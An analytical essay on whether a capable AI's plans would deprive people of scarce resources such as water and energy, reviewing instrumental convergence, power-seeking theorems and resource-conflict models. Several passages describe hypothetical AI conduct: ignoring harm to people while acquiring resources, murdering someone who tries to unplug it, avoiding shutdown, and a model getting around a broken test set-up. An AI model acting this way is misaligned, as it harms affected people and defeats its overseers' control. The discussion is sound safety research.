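# Would a Capable AI's Plans Conflict with Human Access to Scarce Resources?

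## How can a plan with no hostile aim take what people need?

An AI and people are in a resource conflict when carrying out the AI's plan leaves people with less of something they need, with or without violence. Energy, land, water, minerals and computing hardware are useful for almost any large undertaking, and people need many of the same things, so an AI could leave people worse off without wishing to harm them. AI safety researchers have long debated how likely such conflicts are. Some writers think a capable AI would find ways to get what it needs without depriving anyone. Others reply that it would have no reason to prefer those ways, or that early systems would act before those ways were available.

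Suppose a company tells an AI to double the computing capacity of its data centre in a dry valley. The centre cools its computers by evaporating water, so twice the computers will need about twice the water. The valley's only water is in an aquifer (a layer of water-bearing rock) that local farms already pump from. The AI could take the farms' water by buying up wells or drilling deeper ones. It could pay for a desalination plant on the coast and a pipeline inland. Or it could redesign the cooling to recirculate the same water in a closed loop, which takes more machinery and electricity. Only the first plan would deprive the farmers of their harvest, and the company didn't mention farmers in its instruction.

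### The terms

In the valley, computing capacity is the AI's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Water is an *instrumental goal*, which the AI seeks only to cool the computers that provide this capacity. If it could cool them without water, it would stop seeking water from the aquifer.

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly all he means by intelligence. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that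 the man could still be a superb planner.

A resource is *scarce* if, at a given time and place, one party's use of it leaves less for others. Water is scarce for a farmer whose well runs dry in August, even though the Earth holds an enormous amount of it. A *non-conflicting solution* is a plan that meets the AI's need without reducing what people can obtain. Closed-loop cooling is an example, provided that the extra electricity it uses does not reduce anyone else's supply.

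Buying the wells is a less clear case. The owners who sell prefer the money to the water. But the farm workers, and the neighbour whose own well taps the same aquifer, lose out even though they sold nothing. For them this is a resource conflict, although nobody broke a law.

A *locally rational plan* is the best plan for one agent, task or period, ignoring its effects on everything else. Pumping the aquifer hard may be locally rational for this year's expansion even if the data centre itself runs short of water in ten years. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) remarked that a conflict between two or more "local rationalities" often causes irrationality in the whole. He was referring to agents made of many parts, but the remark applies equally well to a valley with many data centres.

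### Loss, attack and extinction

Discussions of AI and resources often fail to distinguish between people losing access to something, being attacked, and dying out. Arguments for these outcomes need different premises.

People can lose access to a resource simply because an AI's plan uses it, as when a data centre's pumps lower the water table that farmers rely on. An attack also requires that people stand in the AI's way and that removing them seems easier to it than working around them. For example, the AI might sabotage the farmers' pumps after they win a court order against the data centre. Extinction requires far more than either, and a data centre in one valley would not come close to causing it. It would take either a plan so large that it used up what people everywhere need to live, or an AI that treated all of humanity as an obstacle and had the power to act on that.

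People could die out without being attacked if machinery covered enough farmland. An AI could also attack people over something that is hardly a resource, such as its off switch.

Bostrom makes three separate claims about an AI whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. First, he warns against assuming that it would limit itself so as not to infringe materially on human interests. Second, he argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, "if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". Third, he argues that it would destroy the human species if it expected to get more decimals that way than from continued cooperation. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the third, and evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the third.

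### Finding a harmless plan and preferring it

To choose the closed loop, the AI must first think of it, which takes knowledge and search. More capable systems should be better at both. The AI must also rank the closed loop above the pumps, which is all "prefer" means here. The system need not feel anything about farmers. The ranking depends on the AI's goal and on what each plan requires, and it is much less obvious that greater capability makes the AI more likely to rank the closed loop first.

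An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the AI has found all three plans and each delivers the full doubling. Taking the farms' water costs $10 million, the closed loop $25 million and desalination $60 million. If the goal is capacity at the lowest cost, the AI takes the water, even though it knows about the two harmless plans. The *cost of sparing* is what an AI gives up, measured by its own goals, when it leaves people the resources they need. Here it is $15 million, the difference between the cheapest plan and the cheapest harmless one.

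Now give the farms some weight. Let the first plan deprive them of 3 million cubic metres of water, and let the AI count each lost cubic metre as a cost of *w* dollars. Taking the water then counts as 10 + 3*w* million dollars, against 25 million for the closed loop. The AI switches to the closed loop when

10 + 3*w* > 25, that is, when *w* > 5.

At four dollars a cubic metre, the AI does care about the farms in a sense, but they lose just as much water as they would if it did not. The calculation is the same if *w* comes from outside, as a fine or a water price that the AI cannot avoid. That is one reason law and bargaining power matter so much to the dispute.

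If the AI happens to invent a closed cooling loop that costs $8 million, it leaves the farms alone even with *w* at zero. Such cases are possible, and the hope that a very inventive AI would be harmless rests largely on them. But invention also makes taking the water cheaper. An AI that can design a better cooling loop can probably design a better drill or a better way around the water court, and there is no general reason for the cost of the loop to fall faster than the cost of taking the water.

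Even an AI that put *w* at fifty dollars might ruin the farms if it did not know that its new wells drew on their aquifer.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function, the numerical score by which it ranks outcomes, counts only games won against good players. Money and computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to murder the roboticist, since its score gives murder no negative weight. Omohundro expects such systems to be motivated to get others' resources by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". More positively, he also expects them to seek new ways to use existing resources, and mentions solar and fusion energy.

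So he grants that such systems would look for harmless plans. On his account, the choice between fusion and theft depends on how much each adds to the score. Speed matters a lot because resources that arrive sooner can be used for longer, and whoever gets them first can keep others out. The valley's pumps could be running within weeks, while the desalination plant would take years.

### Where the argument comes from

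In an early example, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the example from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In a larger version, described in the AI Alignment Forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry credits Minsky with the idea only tentatively.

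The example is useful because pure mathematics is about as far from a hostile aim as a goal can get. But the story doesn't explain why a system that good at mathematics would need a planet of hardware when a better idea might be enough.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, turned such stories into a general argument. His "drives" are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he claimed that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. In the accompanying talk, he argued that a system pursuing a goal gains from improving itself, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. As it improves, it will remove inconsistencies from its preferences, since others could exploit them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. The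 limit of this process is an agent that maximises expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. For almost any goal, such an agent does better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and by default it gives no weight to the harm it does to others in getting them.

The argument that resource conflicts will arise depends mostly on the last step, which does not follow from the others. An agent can maximise expected utility whether or not its score depends on what happens to farmers. Omohundro claims that simple goals leave farmers out, which seems right for a chess score but is less clear for other systems.

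On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro excludes "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, from his argument. He applies the same logic to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. He rejects the conclusion that nobody should build autonomous systems, and says their builders need to give them goals that match human values. Companies constantly seek resources, but law keeps most of them from outright theft. Omohundro recommends similar legal enforcement for AI, along with cooperative goals built into the system.

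Bostrom's paper gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, and worded it more carefully. His thesis is that several instrumental values, if attained, would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for "a wide range of ...". He infers that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. Bostrom pairs this with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that an AI will care about farmers just because it is intelligent.

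"Many" and "likely" are weaker than Omohundro's "of any design", and Bostrom's paper qualifies the claim further. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. An agent among rivals of similar strength may find that others have already secured what it wanted, and Bostrom concedes that nobody yet fully understands how such rivalry changes the reasoning. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return helps with many human goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. Later critics go further and question how many goals give an AI any reason to keep acquiring resources.

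Bostrom holds that a superintelligence's (an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field) instrumental values are predictable but its specific actions are not, since it could devise plans that no human would think of. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a human can foresee who will win but not the program's next move. In the valley, the thesis predicts that the AI will secure cooling for its computers, but not, by itself, whether it will use the farmers' water to do so.

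### The dispute in outline

People who expect no conflict give several reasons. An AI with a limited goal would need only limited resources and could then stop acquiring them. Resources may be so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, a claim that Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Frank Tipler. An AI may also gain more by trading than by taking, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite J. Storrs Hall for the view that powerful AIs would behave ethically to get the benefits of trade. An AI that could not be sure of winning a fight might do better to bargain. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that such an AI has both a lower chance of success and a weaker motive for conflict than a very powerful one.

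The most common answer is that the AI would be indifferent to people. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the issue is "not malice, but indifference". In a version of the argument that the economist Bryan Caplan discussed at Econlib (2016), an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would, by leaving a person alive, forgo the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

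Another reply is that an AI may have reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the prospect of a rival superintelligence could push a young AI into acting prematurely, and that a plan which takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one which takes a century. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that people can't rely on trade and bargaining, because an agent will cooperate only as long as it gains more from cooperation than from force, and a large enough difference in power removes that incentive. The remaining reply is that people could lose what they need without a powerful AI or any single bad decision. Twenty companies could each tell an AI to expand a data centre in the valley, and each AI could draw an amount of water that the aquifer would easily bear on its own, but their combined use would leave the farms without water.

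## Do most goals give an AI a reason to acquire ever more resources?

Each of the twenty AIs in the valley seeks water because its company asked for more computing. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, an AI that delivers groceries would also have a reason to gather resources, and perhaps to keep gathering them. But even if resources could help with nearly any goal, it doesn't follow that an AI with nearly any goal would try to get them.

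### Goals picked at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues Bostrom moves too quickly from the first claim to the second. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own aims, yet he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

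Single examples can't refute a thesis about most goals, so Gallow works out the odds. He supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent AI wants. The AI's utility function, *D*, gives every possible world *W* (a complete way that things might turn out) a number. Gallow then draws the numbers at random under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
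- Learning the number for one world tells us nothing about the number for any other.

The AI chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) over all worlds, where *D*(*W*) is the utility of world *W* and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* if the AI does *A*. Under these conditions, if two acts have different expected consequences, the AI is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, it is equally likely to prefer seizing an aquifer or leaving it alone.

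Biases appear once the AI has three or more acts to choose from, or makes several choices in a row. One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle, whereas an act that leads to one world for certain depends on a single number, which may be very high or very low. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of σ times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. That is σ for a certain outcome and half of σ for an even chance of four outcomes. The act with the wider spread more often has the highest expected utility, and more often the lowest. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their chances of having the highest expected utility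 are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

A randomly drawn AI also tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later. In one of Gallow's games, the AI can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it takes the first is one in ten. The AI will also more often than not keep its present desires, at least in simple cases. If it replaced them, it would later choose by the new ones and might pass over what it now likes best.

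Gallow confirms that the preservation of desires belongs on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The bias he finds towards having more choices is different, as he shows with a game of Russian roulette. The AI can safely end the game, or it can pull the trigger, which brings a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, the same choice again. A randomly drawn AI is more likely to pull the trigger, because more of its possible plans begin that way. So it can favour having more choices without favouring its own survival, let alone owning land or machines.

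Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default. A future without people might contain fewer choices for the AI, since other agents force decisions on it. A plan to exterminate humanity could leave a great deal to chance, because it would depend heavily on how people responded. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but any given person is unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

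His mathematics is a little less reassuring, because he also proves that when an AI chooses among *n* acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of being chosen. A randomly drawn AI with only the valley's three plans to choose from would have at least a 25 per cent chance of taking the farms' water. With eleven plans the guaranteed minimum drops below 0.1 per cent, so the result matters only when the AI has few options.

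I think the random draw is the weaker part of the argument for anyone who wants to predict real systems.

An AI that wants digits of pi would give nearly the same score to all worlds that contain equally many digits. Gallow's third condition makes such a pattern extremely unlikely, because under it even two worlds that differ by a grain of sand get unrelated scores. The typical AI in his model has no goal that anyone could put into words, and it is hard to say what it would use energy for. Gallow could answer that he took the assumption of total ignorance from his opponents. He grants that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. His result therefore undermines the argument from total ignorance more than it is informative about AIs with recognisable goals.

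### What power buys

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis while assuming less about how an AI's preferences are drawn. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an AI that is indifferent to everything. The scores of different outcomes need not be independent.

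Tarsney defines an agent's power in a given position by the range of lotteries it can choose from there. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. In the simplest comparison, the stronger position offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and more. A randomly drawn agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position. In a stricter version, the stronger position extends the range in every direction, and the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney also swaps outcomes around to compare positions that may not offer the same ones, and gets weaker results.

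He suggests that money, energy and computing power can make an agent better able to bring about any outcome. Consider an example with invented figures, in which three outcomes are possible. With little computing, an AI can raise the probability of the outcome it prefers to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. With more computing, it can reach 70 per cent and leave 15 per cent for each of the others, so the extra computing helps whichever outcome it prefers.

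It would also take risks to get it. If the AI scores one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it will accept a probability *p* of ending up with nothing as long as

(1 − *p*) × 0.7 > 0.5, that is, as long as *p* is below about 29 per cent.

Gallow objects that the usefulness of power can be trivial. Power is useful if an agent can get it without giving anything up, but so are birthday candles. Tarsney's agents will give something up or run a risk to get power, which is more than the trivial claim implies.

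But few real choices fit the definition. Most close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what a randomly drawn agent will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get one of the other three with equal probability. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers X, where it can be sure of avoiding that outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers Y, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position an agent will seek without knowing which kind of agent it is.

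The prediction is firmer for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects most maximisers to find absolute power tempting unless they can already expect a very good outcome or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. He thinks the thesis may have relatively little predictive value in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things the agent wants. An AI that has to deal with its owners, a water court and nineteen rival data centres is in that kind of world.

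Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, which gives every one of them absolute power over the pizza. With a scarce resource such as the aquifer, deference is not enough to keep one party's power from coming at another's expense.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

In the valley, a cheap supply of water would be useful to the AI whether or not the AI decided to take it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares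 about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad expects AIs to be somewhat misaligned, but slight misalignment may not matter. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed that concern. He doubts that training will produce such systems, because language models understand morality well. For example, he asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence about what an AI with a laboratory would do, since recognising a wrong answer in conversation is easier than acting well over a long task.

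He also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that collect rewards as they move between states. Roughly, if one move opens up more possibilities than another, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour that move as favour the other. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

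Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals would lead the agent there. Either adding such states is a very easy way to make an AI safe, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. The second seems far more likely, and it means that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

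It also doesn't follow from the number of bad reward functions that an agent could easily have had one. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but that doesn't mean Thorstad, who would help her, could easily have been a robber.

The best reply to Thorstad starts from Tarsney's point that agents will accept some loss or risk to gain power. (Tarsney was answering Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, not the 2026 one.) Thorstad doesn't take the bank's money because his other values outweigh it. In the valley example, this is like having a high *w*, the weight on each cubic metre that the farms lose. If an AI's *w* is zero, only the expense and the risk of getting caught count against taking more, and Thorstad's example removes that risk. His restraint is therefore not evidence about an AI unless someone shows that the AI holds similar values strongly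 enough.

That reply doesn't show that an AI would lack those values, and Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to instil them. But he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

Gallow and Thorstad also argue against a much stronger claim than is needed for a conflict over resources. Thorstad agrees that most people pursue money some of the time, and ordinary commercial activity is enough to lower a water table.

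### Goals that run out

An AI might have a reason to acquire some resources without having a reason to acquire ever more. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) accepts that a maximiser would want to control everything for many of the goals it might have. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they would still conflict if there wasn't enough energy for both projects. She makes exceptions for goals that are easily satisfied and goals that concern only the near future. For example, a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People rarely have goals for a hundred years from now, so Grace sees only a limited commercial reason to train AIs to have such distant goals, though training might produce them anyway.

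The AI in the valley has a bounded goal, since its company asked it only to double capacity. Water beyond what that requires could still make success more likely. Suppose the cooling system has a 99 per cent chance of working, and each spare well cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of a hundred. One spare well brings the chance of success to 99.99 per cent and a second to 99.9999 per cent. If the AI aims only to maximise that chance, it keeps drilling for smaller and smaller gains. If it counts each well as a loss of 0.1 percentage points, it drills one and stops. A *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any good enough result, drills none if its standard is 95 per cent.

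A bounded goal therefore stops an AI from acquiring more resources only if acquiring them also has drawbacks for the AI, or if the AI is willing to accept less than the best outcome. Even then, it may take more than its neighbours can spare before it stops. Doubling the data centre could be enough to dry out the farms.

Shortening an AI's time horizon makes it less likely to try to take everything, but it can make the local conflict more likely. An AI that values only the computing done this year has no reason to build an industrial empire that will bring benefits only in fifty years. It also has no reason to wait for a desalination plant when the pumps would be ready much sooner.

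### Systems with many values

All of this assumes that the AI maximises something. Grace doubts that useful systems must come close to doing so. No physical system can calculate the best act in every situation, and she calls systems that push towards a goal without being true maximisers "pseudo-agents". A thermostat is a very simple example. A system that kept your room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire would be much closer to a true maximiser. A robot running on a huge number of if-then rules might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied.

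In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that real intelligence has to work without a single scale of value. Evolution gave animals many partial checks on their behaviour, such as taste, pain and fear, and humans also have social norms. Each check responds to its own circumstances, and no single measure combines them. For example, a person on a diet eats without restraint when hungry but remembers the diet when less hungry. When one value favours an extreme plan, others restrain it. Heylighen thinks language models pick up a similar mixture of values from human writing and choose steps that are plausible in context, so a model told to maximise paperclip production would not suggest using human flesh as raw material.

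He adds that a strict maximiser could not work through all the possibilities it would face in the world. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and then all the ways its remedies might interact.

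This rules out perfect maximisers, but a resource conflict can arise without one. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without examining all 10<sup>88</sup> move sequences. An AI could likewise follow the rough rule that spare energy is usually useful. This rule especially helps an agent that can't foresee which obstacles it will meet.

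Heylighen's point about many values is stronger, though it works best against bizarre plans. Human writing gives a model ample reason to reject a factory that consumes people, but it also describes many businesses that bought up wells and drilled deeper ones. A system that looks for plausible steps may therefore treat pumping the aquifer as a normal way to expand a data centre. Heylighen accepts that an AI may harm others while trying to help a well-meaning user, and he relies on better training and guardrails to prevent this.

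### Would the limits last?

Yudkowsky expects developers to replace any AI that is content with few resources. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he thinks such problems require a system that notices its errors, backs up and tries again. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that got around a broken test set-up to complete a computer security exercise. If one company stops building such systems, he expects its competitors to carry on.

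Companies have good commercial reasons to build AIs that persist at a task, but an AI can persist without seeking ever more resources. The chess engine Stockfish doesn't give up a pawn without good reason, yet it never tries to buy a faster computer, because its search covers only chess moves. That limit offers less protection as companies give AIs broader work. An AI that manages a data centre's supplies can consider acquiring wells and power contracts.

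Customers also have reason to avoid maximisers. Grace argues that if maximisers tend to cause damage, buyers will prefer systems that achieve most of what they want with fewer side effects, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules. She still expects AIs to have more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. In the farmers' case, the company would replace an AI that wrecked its servers much sooner than one that dried out the farmers' fields. Heylighen says that people select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive rather than greedy. But a submissive AI will still seek water if its owner wants it. Commercial selection gives us good reason to expect AIs that work hard to get resources for their customers, but much less reason to expect AIs that want endless resources for themselves.

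Yudkowsky's more technical reply is that a satisficer may not stay harmless. It accepts any plan that is good enough, and that may include building a maximiser to do the job. He compares it to a lazy person whose easiest option might be to create hard-working genies.

The logic is sound, but it establishes only that this could happen. Many plans that involve no maximiser would also satisfy the satisficer, and its choice depends on how it searches and breaks ties. The risk grows with repeated decisions. If one decision in a thousand led to a maximising successor, the chance of at least one after a thousand decisions would be about 63 per cent, and even one might be hard to undo. On the other hand, a satisficer might reject the plan because a successor with a slightly different goal could ruin the good enough result. Even a maximising successor will stop drilling if its goal is bounded and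 each well has some drawback for it.

Yudkowsky also tentatively suggests that unlimited goals are simpler than goals with limits on space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred values, he thinks at least one of them could probably always benefit from a little more energy. He offers no experiment to support this, but it is his best answer to Heylighen, because even if most of an AI's values are limited, one open-ended value could keep it acquiring resources indefinitely. Whether it took them from people would depend on its other values. If those made sparing the farmers worth more to the AI than what it would lose by doing so, it would look for energy and water elsewhere.

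## When does a maximising AI strip a place it does not care about?

An AI with an open-ended goal might still leave the valley alone if nothing it wanted was there. It could build its computers in a desert and never think about the farmers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model partly to test this possibility. They planned to present it as a poster at an AI ethics workshop, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares directed. They admit that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro. Writing the argument out is still useful because it makes the assumptions easier to find.

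### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*<sub>i</sub>, such as "orchards above a full aquifer", and the agent chooses an action for every region. The action and the region's current state together determine its next state. People make no decisions and are part of the state of one region, called *h*.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. For example, it can drill only if it sends a drill. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and any returned or new resources are added to the reserves the agent kept. Energy and matter are resources, and so is a technology, because it lets the agent turn other resources into something more useful. The agent can always halt,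 which requires no resources.

A *strategy* is a full list of actions and allocations from the first step to the last. It is *feasible* if the agent has the necessary resources at every step. The agent scores only the final state of the universe, by adding up a separate score for each region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U*<sub>n</sub>(*s*<sub>n</sub>)

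It then picks a feasible strategy with the highest score. The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if *U*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every state the region could be in. An AI that is indifferent to the valley gives orchards, solar panels and bare rock the same score.

Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so felling the orchards can't flood a data centre in the next region, and the farmers can't leave their region to sue anyone.

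### Lunches in someone else's region

An action is *null* if it yields no new resources, and *non-null* if it does. Neither term implies anything about whether the action harms people. An AI that flattened the orchards and gained no resources would be taking a null action. An AI that put solar panels on a barren hillside, or traded with the farmers at a profit, would be taking a non-null action.

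A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action yields something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. But their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if a single step includes both building them and recovering the energy.

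A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan doesn't need there.

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region *i*. If one of its optimal strategies is compatible with a cheap lunch in that region, then it has an optimal strategy that includes a non-null action there. In symbols, let *b* be the optimal strategy, *b*<sub>−i</sub> the part of it outside region *i*, and *c* the cheap lunch. If *b* takes only null actions in region *i*, then

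*U*(*b*<sub>−i</sub> combined with *c*) = *U*(*b*).

To prove this, swap the cheap lunch into the optimal strategy. The null actions that it replaces brought in nothing new, and the lunch gives back everything it uses. So at every step the agent has at least as many resources as before, and it can carry out the rest of its strategy unchanged. The other regions end up exactly as they would have done. Region *i* may end up different, but the agent is indifferent to it, so the total score is the same and the new strategy is also optimal. (If *b* already had a non-null action in region *i*, there was nothing to prove.)

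A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so where one exists the conclusion holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere.

But the agent may have another optimal strategy in which it never touches the valley, and the model has no rule for choosing between strategies with equal scores. Theorem 1 therefore shows that the agent's indifference doesn't protect the farmers, but not that the agent will take anything from them.

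### From one best plan to every best plan

Theorem 2 gives a stronger conclusion by adding the condition that the resources are actually useful. Let *u* be the highest score that the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *V* be the score that it can get from them if it also has the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in region *i*, and suppose the lunch supplies those resources in time. If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and

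*V* > *u*,

then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

In the proof, region *i* adds a fixed number *k* to the total, whatever happens to it. A strategy with only null actions there scores at most *u* + *k*, while one that gains resources there and uses them elsewhere scores *V* + *k*, which is more. So no strategy that leaves the region's resources alone is optimal.

Suppose an AI wants a thousand computers and can cool them all with seawater. Pumping the valley's aquifer as well would add nothing, so a plan that includes pumping is at best as good as one that doesn't. If seawater can cool only 900 computers and the aquifer could cool the rest, every best plan includes pumping.

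Theorem 3 allows for an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores that it could give region *i*. Every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there if

*V* > *u* + Δ.

At worst, taking the resources leaves region *i* in the state the agent likes least, when it would otherwise have been in the state the agent likes most. The difference in value to the agent between these states is Δ, so a gain of more than Δ elsewhere outweighs any loss in the region.

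This is the comparison from the valley example, with *V* − *u* in place of the $15 million saving. The gain is limited by what the region's own resources can do, so a large universe does not guarantee a gain above Δ. For example, one valley's water can cool only so many computers, however many more the agent wants. The exception is a resource that can be used to produce more of itself, such as a factory that builds other factories, which build more in turn.

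### Eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with the *Bit Universe*. Each region is a row of bits, and every bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Each 1 that remains at the end adds its region's weight to the score. The agent can burn at most one bit and change at most one bit per region in each step, but it can take any number of steps.

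In a small example with invented starting bits, the human region has four 1s, each of weight *w*. A second region has four 0s, and a 1 there would have weight 1. The agent starts with no energy.

If the AI leaves the human region alone, it must get its energy from the second region. It burns two of the 0s there and uses the two units of energy to turn the other two into 1s, scoring 2 from that region and 4*w* from the human one. If it burns all four human bits instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s and score 4. It could also compromise by burning two human bits.

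| Human bits that the agent burns | Score from second region | Score from human region | Total if *w* = 0.4 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4*w* | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2*w* | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The agent burns the whole human region if 4 > 4*w* + 2, or *w* < 0.5. Above 0.5 it spares the whole region. The compromise is never better than both extremes, and at exactly 0.5 all three plans tie. Burning one or three human bits leaves a unit of energy that the agent can't use well. If *w* fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the agent would switch from sparing the whole region to burning it, and the change in *w* would be hard to notice in anything the agent said about its values.

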